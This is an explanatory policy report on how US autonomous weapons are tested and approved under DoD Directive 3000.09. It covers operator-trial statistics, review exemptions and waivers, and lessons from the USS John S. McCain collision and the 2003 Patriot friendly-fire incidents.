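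None of these documents sets a pass mark for operators, and the autonomous systems guidebook gives a reason not to put one in policy. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and praises Directive 3000.09 for setting up a process instead of fixed metrics. A supplier that had to show 95% success, for example, could choose easy pictures or rehearse operators on the test scenarios.

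Still, this is a stronger argument against setting one number for all weapons than against setting one in a single weapon's test plan. The manual already requires independent test data that developers never see, so that they can't tune the AI to the test. A program could protect its number in the same way, by keeping the operators' scenarios secret.

### How many trials are enough

Twenty operators who all succeed make an impressive slide, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If each trial is independent and none fails, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is:

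p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Here n is the number of trials. If the true failure rate were higher than p, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty trials without a failure are too few to show that operators stop 95% of wrong attacks. The program would need 59, or 93 if one failure is allowed. If only 17 of 20 operators succeed, the failure rate in the sample is 15%, but the true rate could be as high as 34%.

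Whether the trials are independent also matters a great deal. A program with five trained operators might give each of them 12 alerts and report 60 trials. But each operator will probably either understand the countdown all 12 times or misunderstand it all 12 times. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, a modest figure invented for illustration, the 60 trials contain about as much information as 19 independent ones. Sixty successes would then still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 15%. Adding operators would help much more than giving each operator more alerts.

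A small program may not have 59 trained operators. It can train more for the trial, which costs money, or make a weaker claim, such as "We tested 20 operators and can rule out a failure rate above 14%." That finding is still respectable, and the officials who must accept the risk would learn more from it than from a report that the interface "was found to be understandable".

### How much time is enough

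Average reaction times are similarly misleading, because the slow responses are the ones likely to exceed a weapon's time limit. Most people usually react fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. A lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale, often describes reaction times reasonably well.

Suppose that operators take a median of 8 seconds to recognise a wrong target and stop the attack, with a geometric standard deviation of 1.6. About two-thirds of the times then lie between 8 ÷ 1.6 and 8 × 1.6, or 5 and 12.8 seconds. The share that misses the 20-second limit is:

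1 − Φ(ln(20 ÷ median) ÷ ln 1.6)

Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. With a median of 8 seconds, 2.6% of responses miss the 20-second limit. Increasing the median by half, to 12 seconds, raises that share more than fivefold, to about 14%. To get it down to 1%, the program would need a median of about 6.7 seconds.

Delays in the radio link reduce the time available to the operator. If the stop signal takes two seconds to reach the munition, the operator has 18 seconds, and the failure rate at a median of 8 seconds rises from 2.6% to 4.2%.

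The effect is larger when two alerts arrive together. Two decisions of 8 seconds each would fit into 20 seconds, but the operator can't begin the second until the first is finished, and either may take longer. With the same spread of times, the operator would finish the second decision too late about 30% of the time, so a limit of two countdowns is not enough by itself. Lengthening the countdown to 30 seconds would reduce the share of late decisions to about 5%, and starting the second countdown only after the operator has dealt with the first might do the same.

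These percentages depend on the invented spread, and real operators' response times may not follow a lognormal curve. A program can replace the invented spread with times it measures itself. It should also report the share of late responses separately for one, two and more alerts, because a single average for the whole trial would hide the difference.

### What a good trial can still miss

Even a large test provides little evidence about rare events. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take nearly 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers can save time by making the rare event common, but that changes how people behave. An operator who sees a wrong label on every third alert will examine each picture suspiciously, but is more likely to miss a wrong label in service, where they should be much rarer.

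The manual calls for simulation in testing infrequent and dangerous conditions. Simulation helps because testers cannot fly an armed munition at an occupied civilian lorry to see whether the operator stops it. However, the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, published two months after the manual, judged that modelling and simulation was "not yet ready" for testing such systems under realistic mission conditions. Simulated camera images may be too clear, making it easier for operators to tell lorries from radar vehicles than it would be through real haze. A program could check for this by having the same operators judge a sample of real recordings.

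Fatigue is easier to test than fear, but testing it is inconvenient. A trial that starts at nine in the morning with rested volunteers will not show how operators perform in the tenth hour of a night shift. The autonomous systems guidebook recommends measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue, but states that its methods assume fairly predictable human responses, which may not hold under stress. A program can keep people awake and busy, but it can't ethically reproduce the fear of being under fire.

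Boredom may be just as important. According to the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, users often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks, and testers should consider evaluating both the system and its users after fielding. Few trials last long enough to reveal this loss of engagement. Operators in a week-long trial may stay alert because they know they are being watched and expect something to happen.

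Enemies will also try to counter fielded systems. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that "the adversary always gets a vote." Under the manual, live-fire tests of survivability and lethality must include attempts to evade the AI. But an enemy could target the operator instead. If it learned that people make poor decisions when several alerts coincide, it could reveal six decoys at once. A team playing the enemy could try this during a trial if the rules let it invent its own tactics.

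Friendly forces also change how they use weapons. The autonomous systems guidebook describes how crews learned to use the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles. A service that had tested the console over empty desert might later use it at the edge of a town. Operators would see the same display but have far more civilian vehicles to rule out in the same 20 seconds.

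Software changes are the most predictable of these problems. After initial operational testing, Directive 3000.09 requires the department to check that further changes have not degraded "critical safety features" and to identify any new operating states. The manual also requires test agencies to help evaluate changes in effectiveness caused by updates or drift. Drift is the gradual decline in an AI's performance when conditions differ from those in which it was trained.

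An update can make operators perform worse even if it adds no operating state and leaves the screen unchanged. Suppose a new classifier is right 99% of the time instead of 90%, but makes its remaining mistakes on different vehicles. Operators who learned to distrust labels on lorries with dishes would now be watching for the wrong thing, and they would see so few errors that they might stop looking. The old trial results would no longer apply. The decision to repeat the trial may depend on whether the service counts the operator among the weapon's critical safety features. That would be hard to deny if the program's safety case relied on the operator to stop wrong strikes.

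## Who checks the interface before fielding, and which weapons escape the check?

Under the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, still the latest public text, three senior Pentagon officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Only the second approval includes an explicit check that trained operators can readily understand the interface. Many weapons need neither approval, and the officials who run their purchase judge the interface themselves.

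### Who decides

Three Department of Defense officials must all approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

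This change in who votes is awkward for interface review, because the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office is responsible for the department's HSI policy, votes only at the stage that doesn't require anyone to examine the interface.

A working group supports the officials. Its members come from the officials' offices, the Joint Staff, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, and the director of operational testing. The under secretary for personnel and readiness, who sets training policy for these weapons, has no seat. There is also no seat for a human factors specialist, though an office might send one.

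### What they verify

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | The weapon's capabilities, interface, doctrine, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to allow it |
| Interface | Not named | Readily understandable to trained operators, with transparent feedback and clear procedures |
| Time and area of attacks | The design keeps them within what commanders and operators intend | Not named |
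| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and the concept of use account for it | Not named |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly |
| Training | Not named | Available, periodically reviewed and used |
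| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary review complete | Review complete |

For most programs, formal development begins after the preliminary design review, a meeting at which engineers examine the first full design. A draft of the example console's screen could therefore exist when the three officials first consider the weapon. They could ask how one operator is supposed to judge six targets in 20 seconds, since the item on human judgment is broad enough to cover that question. The item on failures would cover it too, because a confusing interface can cause a failure. But if the service showed them a drawing with a stop button, the officials might reasonably move on to the legal review.

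By the time the interface appears on the list, the company has built the console and the service has trained people to use it. Refusing it then means paying for a redesign and delaying the weapon. Officials who dislike the interface will probably be tempted to accept a limit on simultaneous launches instead.

The wording before fielding is stronger in one respect, because the interface must have been "demonstrated" to allow human judgment, which suggests evidence from trials with operators. However, this requirement covers the interface together with training, tactics and doctrine, so a service could argue that good training makes up for a poor interface. The separate item on the interface partly rules out that argument, but it does not mention a demonstration or set a pass mark.

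The earlier review could easily include the interface. The officials would need only the task timeline, not a finished screen. For the console, that timeline shows 48 seconds of work to be done in 20 seconds.

Some weapons get only the later review. The department requires both reviews for a weapon that it develops and then fields, which implies that a munition bought ready-made needs approval only before fielding. Prototypes used in operations also need that approval, because "fielding" covers any operational use, whatever the method of purchase. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that science and technology work does not count either.

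Changes made after approval are a bigger gap. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. That list does not include the interface or the number of weapons per operator. If the service gave each console operator 12 munitions instead of six, for the same mission against the same radar vehicles, it could argue that the old approval still applied. The directive separately requires monitoring and testing of design changes, but that work would not necessarily return the weapon to the three officials for review.

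### Which weapons are exempt

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, by intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels
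- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment, so a gun that selects people as targets cannot use them.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for defending people. It does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack, and it is not confined to local defence. The usual reason for letting a ship's gun fire by itself is that sailors will die if it waits, so it is odd to set fewer conditions when the boat under threat is empty and there is less reason to hurry.

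The example console doesn't qualify for any of the four exemptions. It is autonomous, it hunts radar vehicles instead of defending something, and its munitions carry warheads. Under the department's flow chart, it needs a full review before development and again before fielding, assuming it is a new weapon and not a close variant of an approved one.

One change of design would take it out. If each munition had to wait for the operator's approval before attacking, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt. The designers would also have to leave out any setting that restored automatic attack, since a weapon with both modes needs the review. Other changes would have the same effect:

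| Change to the console | Exempt? | What happens to the operator's task |
|---|---|---|
| The operator must approve each attack | Yes, as semi-autonomous | Silence now prevents a strike, but a misleading picture can still cause one |
| The munitions intercept drones attacking a crewed base, and the operator can stop them | Yes, as defence of an installation | Probably less time for each decision |
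| The munitions protect an uncrewed supply convoy from attacking drones, and the operator can stop them | Yes, as defence of uncrewed vehicles | The same task, with no crew to protect |
| A jammer replaces each warhead | Yes, as non-lethal and non-kinetic | A mistake is less likely to kill anyone |
| The operator can choose between approval and automatic attack | No | The operator must also remember which mode is on |

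In the two defensive cases, the exemption depends on the job the service gives the weapon, so an exempt console could have the same screen and the same faults as one that needs a review.

Exemption can also depend on how a military service intends to use a weapon. Tan points out that some weapons can already operate autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. One example is the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can find and track targets by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. If the service intends to use such a drone that way, and the drone has no autonomous mode, it needs no senior review. A commander who later wanted to remove the operator's approval step would need a senior review, because combatant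 commanders must not use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval.

Tan's example of a tank formation shows how an exemption might fail during a mission. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, which seems to count as a "specific target group". By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose or have begun selecting targets on their own. The answer determines whether the weapon should have had a senior review.

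The service initially decides whether a weapon is exempt. It may ask the working group for advice but does not have to. The acquisition under secretary must ensure that the department's guidance requires a written record of why a weapon is exempt. The record should be made before development and again before fielding, on every acquisition pathway. An inspector can read the record later, but the directive does not name anyone who must check it when it is made.

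### Who judges an exempt weapon

An exempt weapon must still meet the interface requirement, and its military service must still test it realistically. But the decision to buy and field it goes through the ordinary acquisition system, where the person who evaluates the interface is usually also responsible for the program's schedule.

For many drones, a single official now determines when a system is ready for mass production. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created the post, a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, on 29 June 2026 in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The manager controls smaller drones, ground robots, counter-drone weapons and the software for autonomy and swarming, but not current major programs. The manager also decides whether programs pass their milestones, sets safety certification standards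 and oversees operational testing.

This concentration of power could help operators. A manager could set a common technical standard requiring every drone console to show the weapon's next action, and could halt the fielding of any drone that failed to meet it, as far as the law allows. No one could do this across all the services when each bought its own drones. However, Hegseth's memo calls speed of execution "paramount" and requires monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary. A manager under that pressure is unlikely to hold back a drone if four in 20 operators misread a countdown.

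The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or exempt the manager's weapons from the senior review. It does put the reviewers closer to the programs they review, because three of the four officials who take part in senior reviews are on the manager's executive board. They are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for acquisition and for research. The fourth, the under secretary for policy, is not listed as a member. That under secretary still leads on policy for unmanned systems but must coordinate it with the manager.

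The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may complicate this further. If Congress does not grant it the powers its planners want, the secretary can delegate existing ones, according to a memo reported by Vincent. Any weapons the command bought itself would still need the approvals, but the 2023 text gives the command no specific duty to submit them for review and no duty to design the interface.

### The waiver

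In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Under the directive, a service cannot request the waiver itself and has to persuade one of the four officials who conduct the reviews to request it.

The Department of Defense does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review after the emergency. If the deputy secretary waived the review for the console during a war, the munitions could remain in service for years without one. The interface requirement and the duty to test would still apply, since they are in other parts of the directive, but the three people who conduct the review would not ask for the evidence.

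The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress can then object, though the weapon may already be in use. The deputy secretary, who can waive the review of a drone, also chairs the portfolio manager's executive board and so has a part in getting drones delivered.

### What the operational test office can do

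The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the department's operational testing, has a representative in the working group but no vote in the senior review. The director may still have more influence over the interface than the officials who vote.

That influence comes from approving test plans. A plan sets how many operators take part, how often alerts coincide and whether any of the software's labels are wrong. If the console's plan had one alert at a time and no wrong labels, the director could send it back in time to arrange a better trial. Otherwise, the three officials would receive good results and might never learn how easy the test had been.

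The director approves plans only for major acquisition programs and others designated for oversight. A program to buy a few hundred small munitions might be neither. The service would still have to test them, because the Department of Defense requires realistic testing regardless of oversight status, but the directive would not require the director to approve the plan. The portfolio manager, who has the power to oversee operational testing, can provide some of the missing oversight. Hegseth does not explain in his memo how the manager and the director should divide the work.

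The director's duties after fielding include setting standards for the data that programs collect in service and directing extra tests when an update gives a weapon a new operating state. If the update changes how the weapon moves between states, the director may require a new operational test of the whole system. This could apply to an update that lets a munition return to circling after a stop command and then attack again. A console operator trained on the old version would think the stop command had ended the attack.

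Reviewers need time to notice that a test plan never has two alerts arrive together, and later to see who was left out of the average in the results. An office that loses staff or money must either read each plan faster or take on fewer programs. Small drone programs would be the easiest to drop, since the directive requires the director's approval for them only if they are designated. Cuts would therefore first affect cheap autonomous weapons that also avoid the senior review, because their test plans might go unseen outside the buying organisation.

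The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon office chosen in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI. The Pentagon office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. At both stages, the senior review includes a check against the department's responsible AI strategy. With so few specialists available, the reviewing officials may have to rely on the service's own assurance that a weapon complies.

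### Whether the counter-drone guidance changes a check

Weapons that shoot down drones over a military base will often be exempt from the senior review because they count as either supervised defence of an installation or jammers. They then get only the ordinary checks, which Hegseth has told the department to speed up.

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes the original memo, dated 28 September. Approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Further terms appear in *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a news report based on the department's announcement:

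- A service will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish a legal review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- Officials can give interim or conditional approval when tests support a low or manageable risk.
- Anyone who denies a request must document the reasons and send them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's counter-drone work.
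- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction also removed a line about coordinating "a fielding review" with the help of a particular deputy general counsel. A footnote explains the change as the removal of references to that lawyer's post, so it was probably not an attempt to abolish the review. Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

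As reported, neither version changes the senior review, its exemptions or the interface requirement. A counter-drone weapon that fires without a supervising operator would still need the three officials' approval, unless it used only non-lethal, non-kinetic force or fell under an earlier approval. The memo does not authorise anyone to compromise safety, according to the same news report.

The ordinary checks do change, and the rule on repeated safety reviews matters most for the interface. Suppose a base has one approved gun, buys a second and assigns both to one operator. The gun, its configuration and its use are the same, so an official could decide that no new review is necessary. But the operator now has two sets of alerts to watch. Whether that is a "material change" depends on whether the official considers the operator part of the system.

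The guidance also requires an official who refuses a weapon to write down the reasons and report the refusal as a risk, even if the weapon is a gun whose operators keep missing friendly aircraft on the display. As reported, it has no matching requirement for the risk of approving a confusing display. Requiring reasons is reasonable, and some refusals are surely just slow paperwork, but a human factors objection is hard to quantify in 30 days if nobody has run the trial yet.

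### What is public about past reviews

According to the Congressional Research Service, senior US officials have not confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. There seems to be no public count of weapons reviewed, approved or refused, so nobody outside the government can tell whether a poor interface has ever kept a weapon from being fielded.

Tan thinks the directive most naturally means that the US military does not currently authorise the use of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and notes that no reports state otherwise. But the department has not said directly that it has none in use. The Congressional Research Service says clearly that the directive does not prohibit such weapons. One can legally enter service once the officials approve it, and the public might not hear of the approval. Tan mentions one project that could eventually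 reach that point, Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

Congress should know more, because the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the secretary to report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes the reports as covering approvals and deployments, so they might leave out rejections, which would be the best evidence that the review can block a weapon.

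### Is certification a better safeguard than the operator?

Some argue that the department should put its effort into certifying the weapon before anyone uses it, rather than into the operator's role, because a person with a few seconds to respond cannot reliably catch the weapon's mistakes.

There is a lot to be said for this. Certification happens in an office or on a test range, where people can argue, repeat an experiment and refuse. It is also much cheaper to test software than people. To show an error rate below one in a thousand, a computer can run an image classifier on the necessary 3,000 or so pictures in minutes, while operators who handled 20 alerts a day would need 150 working days between them. (The pictures do have to be different enough to count as separate trials, and 3,000 frames from one flight are not.)

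Certification is enough when the certified software, running without an operator, causes no more wrong strikes than less accurate software with one. Suppose one version of the console's software mislabels 10 vehicles in 100, and the operator stops nine of the ten wrong attacks. Another version, which the department has certified, mislabels one in 100 and has no operator. Both lead to one wrong strike per 100 alerts, but the certified version doesn't depend on a tired person at a screen.

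Suppose that an unfamiliar kind of netting raises the error rate of both versions to 20 in 100. The certified version makes 20 wrong strikes. The supervised version makes ten, which is still a terrible result, even if the netting confuses the operator so much that the operator stops only half of the wrong attacks. Defenders of certification can answer that the certificate should forbid use in untested conditions. That works for snow, which a commander can see, but not for a trick that the enemy has just invented.

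Correctly identifying a target also does not settle whether to attack it. A munition may correctly identify a radar vehicle parked beside a clinic, and no test of the classifier would count that as an error. A commander can avoid some of these cases by keeping the munitions away from towns, but not all of them, because vehicles move. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." In the same report, Horowitz trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields but would still welcome legislation on the human role in decisions to use force.

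For weapons that get the senior review, the 2023 directive requires officials to see evidence about both the weapon and its interface. Supervised defensive weapons skip that review partly because an operator is present, yet their operators may have the least time to act. The definition makes this worse, because a weapon counts as operator-supervised if it is "designed to" let operators intervene in time. A service can therefore point to the design without showing that any operator has intervened in time.

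Exempting these weapons from approval by three senior Pentagon officials is defensible, because the weapons target equipment, often incoming missiles or drones, and a delay in fielding them can lead to deaths. But a service that claims the exemption should show that ordinary operators can stop a wrong engagement in a trial with several attacks at once. If they succeed only one time in five, the weapon may still be worth having with tight limits on where it can fire, but it should go through the senior review like any other autonomous weapon.

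## What do accidents with fielded systems show about how the standards are enforced?

Accidents with two US systems left enough public evidence to trace poor interfaces back towards the people who bought them. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker while its crew struggled with new touch-screen controls. In 2003 Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The questions for both systems are which human factors requirements applied, whether they were in the contract, whether anyone tested against them, and what changed afterwards.

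The Navy's human factors experts did not review the McCain's console before it went to sea, whereas one of Patriot's worst faults had shown up in exercises many times without being corrected.

### What the McCain's crew misunderstood

The McCain hit the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait at 5:24 a.m. on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. A year earlier, the ship had received the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which put most steering and speed controls on touch screens.

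According to a 2019 ProPublica investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues, the captain distrusted the system, which had raised 63 alerts that August, most of them about steering. About 50 minutes before the collision, after another false alarm, the captain ordered the crew to use the system's backup manual mode. In normal mode, steering passed from one station to another only after sailors at both had pressed a button. Backup mode removed that safeguard so that sailors elsewhere on the ship could take over steering if an attack destroyed the bridge.

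The captain then told the helmsman to keep steering and pass speed control to a sailor at the next station. The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times. During the handover somebody mistakenly transferred the steering too, and the helmsman called out that the steering had failed. In the three minutes and 19 seconds between that call and the collision, the crew acted on three false beliefs.

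| What the crew believed | What was true | Why the mistake was easy to make |
|---|---|---|
| The steering had failed | It worked, but from the next station | The name of the station in control appeared in a small box, in green text a little larger than 12-point type |
| Both propellers were slowing down | Only the left one was, which swung the ship left | The crew had transferred the two controls one at a time, which separated them |
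| The emergency override button would send the steering to the stern, or select a mode that was already on | It would have returned the steering to the helmsman | Sailors had learned the wrong meaning in training |

The last row comes from *The Blame Root Cause* (Paradies, 2019), an accident consultant's account. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* lists the investigators' 27 findings, including that pressing the button at once would probably have avoided the collision. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations.

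The first row matters most for anyone who checks interfaces. The screen showed which station controlled the steering, so an inspector with a list of required information could have marked that item as met. Only a trial with sailors under pressure would have shown that they missed this information.

The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". But it identified the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The sailors were also acutely tired. Miller and colleagues report that the chief petty officer who trained them on the system had received less than an hour of instruction.

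So many causes acted together that nobody can say how much the screen contributed to the accident. Two months earlier, USS *Fitzgerald*, which still had the older controls, collided with a cargo ship, killing seven sailors.

### Which requirements applied to the bridge

Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship programs, said in 2019 that no particular specification governed how builders designed a bridge (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). Paradies writes that the console should have met the Department of Defense's human factors standards, but that the NTSB found the propulsion controls and the menus for transferring steering did not.

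Both accounts could be right, because a department-wide standard binds a supplier only through the contract. The Navy is partly at fault whether or not the contract cited one. It either accepted a console that failed a cited standard or agreed to a contract without one, which left the supplier, Northrop Grumman, with no such requirement to breach.

The US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found that recent contracts had delivered safety-critical equipment without effective reviews of the interface. The console's mix of touch screens and physical controls, its crowded layout and its use of colour fell short of good industrial practice. The Navy had a centre of human factors expertise at Dahlgren in Virginia, but its leading experts had taken no part in specific reviews of the new bridge systems and had gaps in their knowledge of modern standards for safety-critical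 controls.

The US Navy had ample policy on human systems integration (HSI). Its *Naval HSI Management Plan* (2010) describes an HSI instruction that took effect in 2009 and a rule that programs report on their HSI activities at several stages of acquisition. Some of this policy came after July 2008, when the Navy announced its first contract for the bridge system. The reporting rule also covers only HSI activities, so a program can report them fully without showing that a sailor can hand over the steering.

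The stronger explanation is that no single office was responsible for the bridge. Separate offices bought its sensors and subsystems, each for its own purposes. On the same ships, the Navy designs the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights, through a rigorous and unified process. This is mildly encouraging for weapon consoles, which are more likely to get the same careful treatment, but less so for a small drone that an office outside that process buys in a hurry.

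The McCain accident involved ship controls, not a weapon, and the ship's turn began with people's inputs, some of them mistaken. The general rules in MIL-STD-1472 work best for that situation, so the accident provides little evidence about whether they suit autonomous weapons. It does suggest that a poor interface can enter service even when suitable rules exist, if no one with the authority to reject it applies them.

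### Sailors found the faults first

Eight of the first 12 ships to receive the earlier version of the system reported intermittently losing throttle control when changing speed quickly. The cause was a difference in how the networked stations handled messages, and the US Navy took nine months to fix it across the fleet. The Navy's reviewers thought analysis and qualification testing should have caught such a fault before delivery.

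Most of the operators interviewed used a trackball and buttons because they considered the touch-screen throttle unusable. A former Navy technician told Miller and colleagues that technicians had sometimes disabled the touch screen altogether because an accidental tap could move the rudder. One component malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships, so the Navy told sailors to delete some of the tracked ships.

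Each of these workarounds kept a ship moving but hid the fault from the people who could have changed the design. A Navy database of problems with major ship systems contained no report mentioning the bridge system until 2018.

The system had no major accident for years, and the raw number of mishaps in the surface fleet was falling slowly before 2017. The Navy's reviewers thought this decline had created a false sense of security. The lack of a major accident was weak evidence that the console was safe, because a rare combination of mode, fatigue and traffic might take years to occur. A single collision is equally weak evidence of how often the console would cause another.

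The reviewers proposed that the Navy should not modernise the controls at all if proper human factors assessment and testing on land would cost too much or take too long. Instruction 5000.95 has no rule this strict.

### What the Navy changed

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* summarises its seven recommendations to the Navy. One was to follow the design principles of ASTM F1166, a civilian standard for ships, when modernising complex systems such as steering. The standard was first published in 1988 (the latest edition is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Human Engineering Design*, 2021), so the Navy could have written it into the original contract. An accident investigator's recommendation does not bind a supplier, so the Navy would have to write the standard into the next contract.

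The recommendation's wording does not demand mechanical controls, though some trade coverage read it that way. The NTSB did point out the advantages of mechanical throttles, and Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the board's explanation that they give the operator "immediate and tactile feedback". A sailor who feels only one lever move may notice that only one propeller is slowing.

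The Navy reached the same conclusion by surveying its crews. Galinis said physical throttles were "probably the number-one feedback from the fleet", and the Navy planned to install the first in the summer of 2020. Miller and colleagues reported a seven-year plan to fit physical throttles and simpler touch screens to new destroyers and 32 existing ones.

The revised system was slow to reach ships. Sullivan (2023), in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, describes sailors from the Fitzgerald practising on it in a Philadelphia laboratory in May 2023. Their ship was not due to receive it until the following year, almost seven years after the McCain collision. Even then, U.S. Naval Institute's *Fleet Needs Common Bridge Navigation System* complained that there were too many variants and urged the Navy to start again with a new design.

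The more promising change is that staff from Dahlgren, including an HSI project lead, ran the training in Philadelphia, whereas the centre's experts had been left out of the reviews in 2017. Before the training, the centre had also made upgrades in response to research and comments from earlier crews.

The Navy penalized the ships' operators and commanders. It disciplined several admirals in charge of the 7th Fleet, to which the McCain belonged, and the ship's captain and the chief petty officer responsible for training pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who developed or deployed the system. The Navy maintained that the system had not played a major role in the accident. A 2018 U.S. Naval Institute article argued that the way to hold the acquisition system accountable is to change it, and recommended a mandatory HSI review early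 in each program. It also described a shortage of people to do such reviews, noting that no Navy student had graduated from the service's resident master's program in HSI in the previous five years.

Punishing crews and fleet commanders may improve seamanship, but it gives the next program office no reason to pay for operator trials, because the office saves money by skipping them while the crew bears most of the risk.

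### Patriot and operators trained to trust it

Patriot is a closer match for the example console because it is a weapon whose software identifies targets. It fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. It was originally designed to defend against aircraft, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving its performance against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

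That investment seems to have worked. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But Patriot also shot down a British jet and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one jet as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

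The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, could not establish the exact causes but identified three shortfalls:

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, known as Mode IV, "performed very poorly".
- The different parts of the air defence network did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

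The board explained that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust the software. This approach would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when people could not keep up. But in Iraq there were only nine missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition flights.

Automation had left the operator with the different and perhaps harder job of noticing the rare occasion when a high-confidence classification was wrong. Training people to trust the software prepares them badly for that job. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley, who studied Patriot for the Army Research Laboratory, writes that the US military has decades of experience with highly automated weapons to learn from, not all of it good.

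Trust was the wrong lesson because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that even rare errors could make most alarms false. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise 41 false alarms, against nine real ones. An operator who believed every alarm would be wrong about four times in five, even though the software was right about 99.9% of the friendly flights.

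The real system did much better than that. About 60 batteries were deployed, so a battery could have observed a friendly flight at most 41,000 × 60, or roughly 2.5 million, times. Two shootings amount to less than one per million. The true rate per observation was higher, because most batteries never observed most flights. Showing in advance, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million trials without an error, which is more than any operator trial could include. Protection against such rare errors has to come partly from outside the software, for example from a working identification system or the reserved return corridors for friendly aircraft that the board recommended.

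### A known fault that nobody fixed

The board's public summary does not mention a human factors standard or a contract clause, and the full report is classified. The public evidence therefore does not show whether Patriot's displays violated any requirement.

According to the summary, the poor performance of Mode IV was "not exactly a surprise", because it had shown up in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

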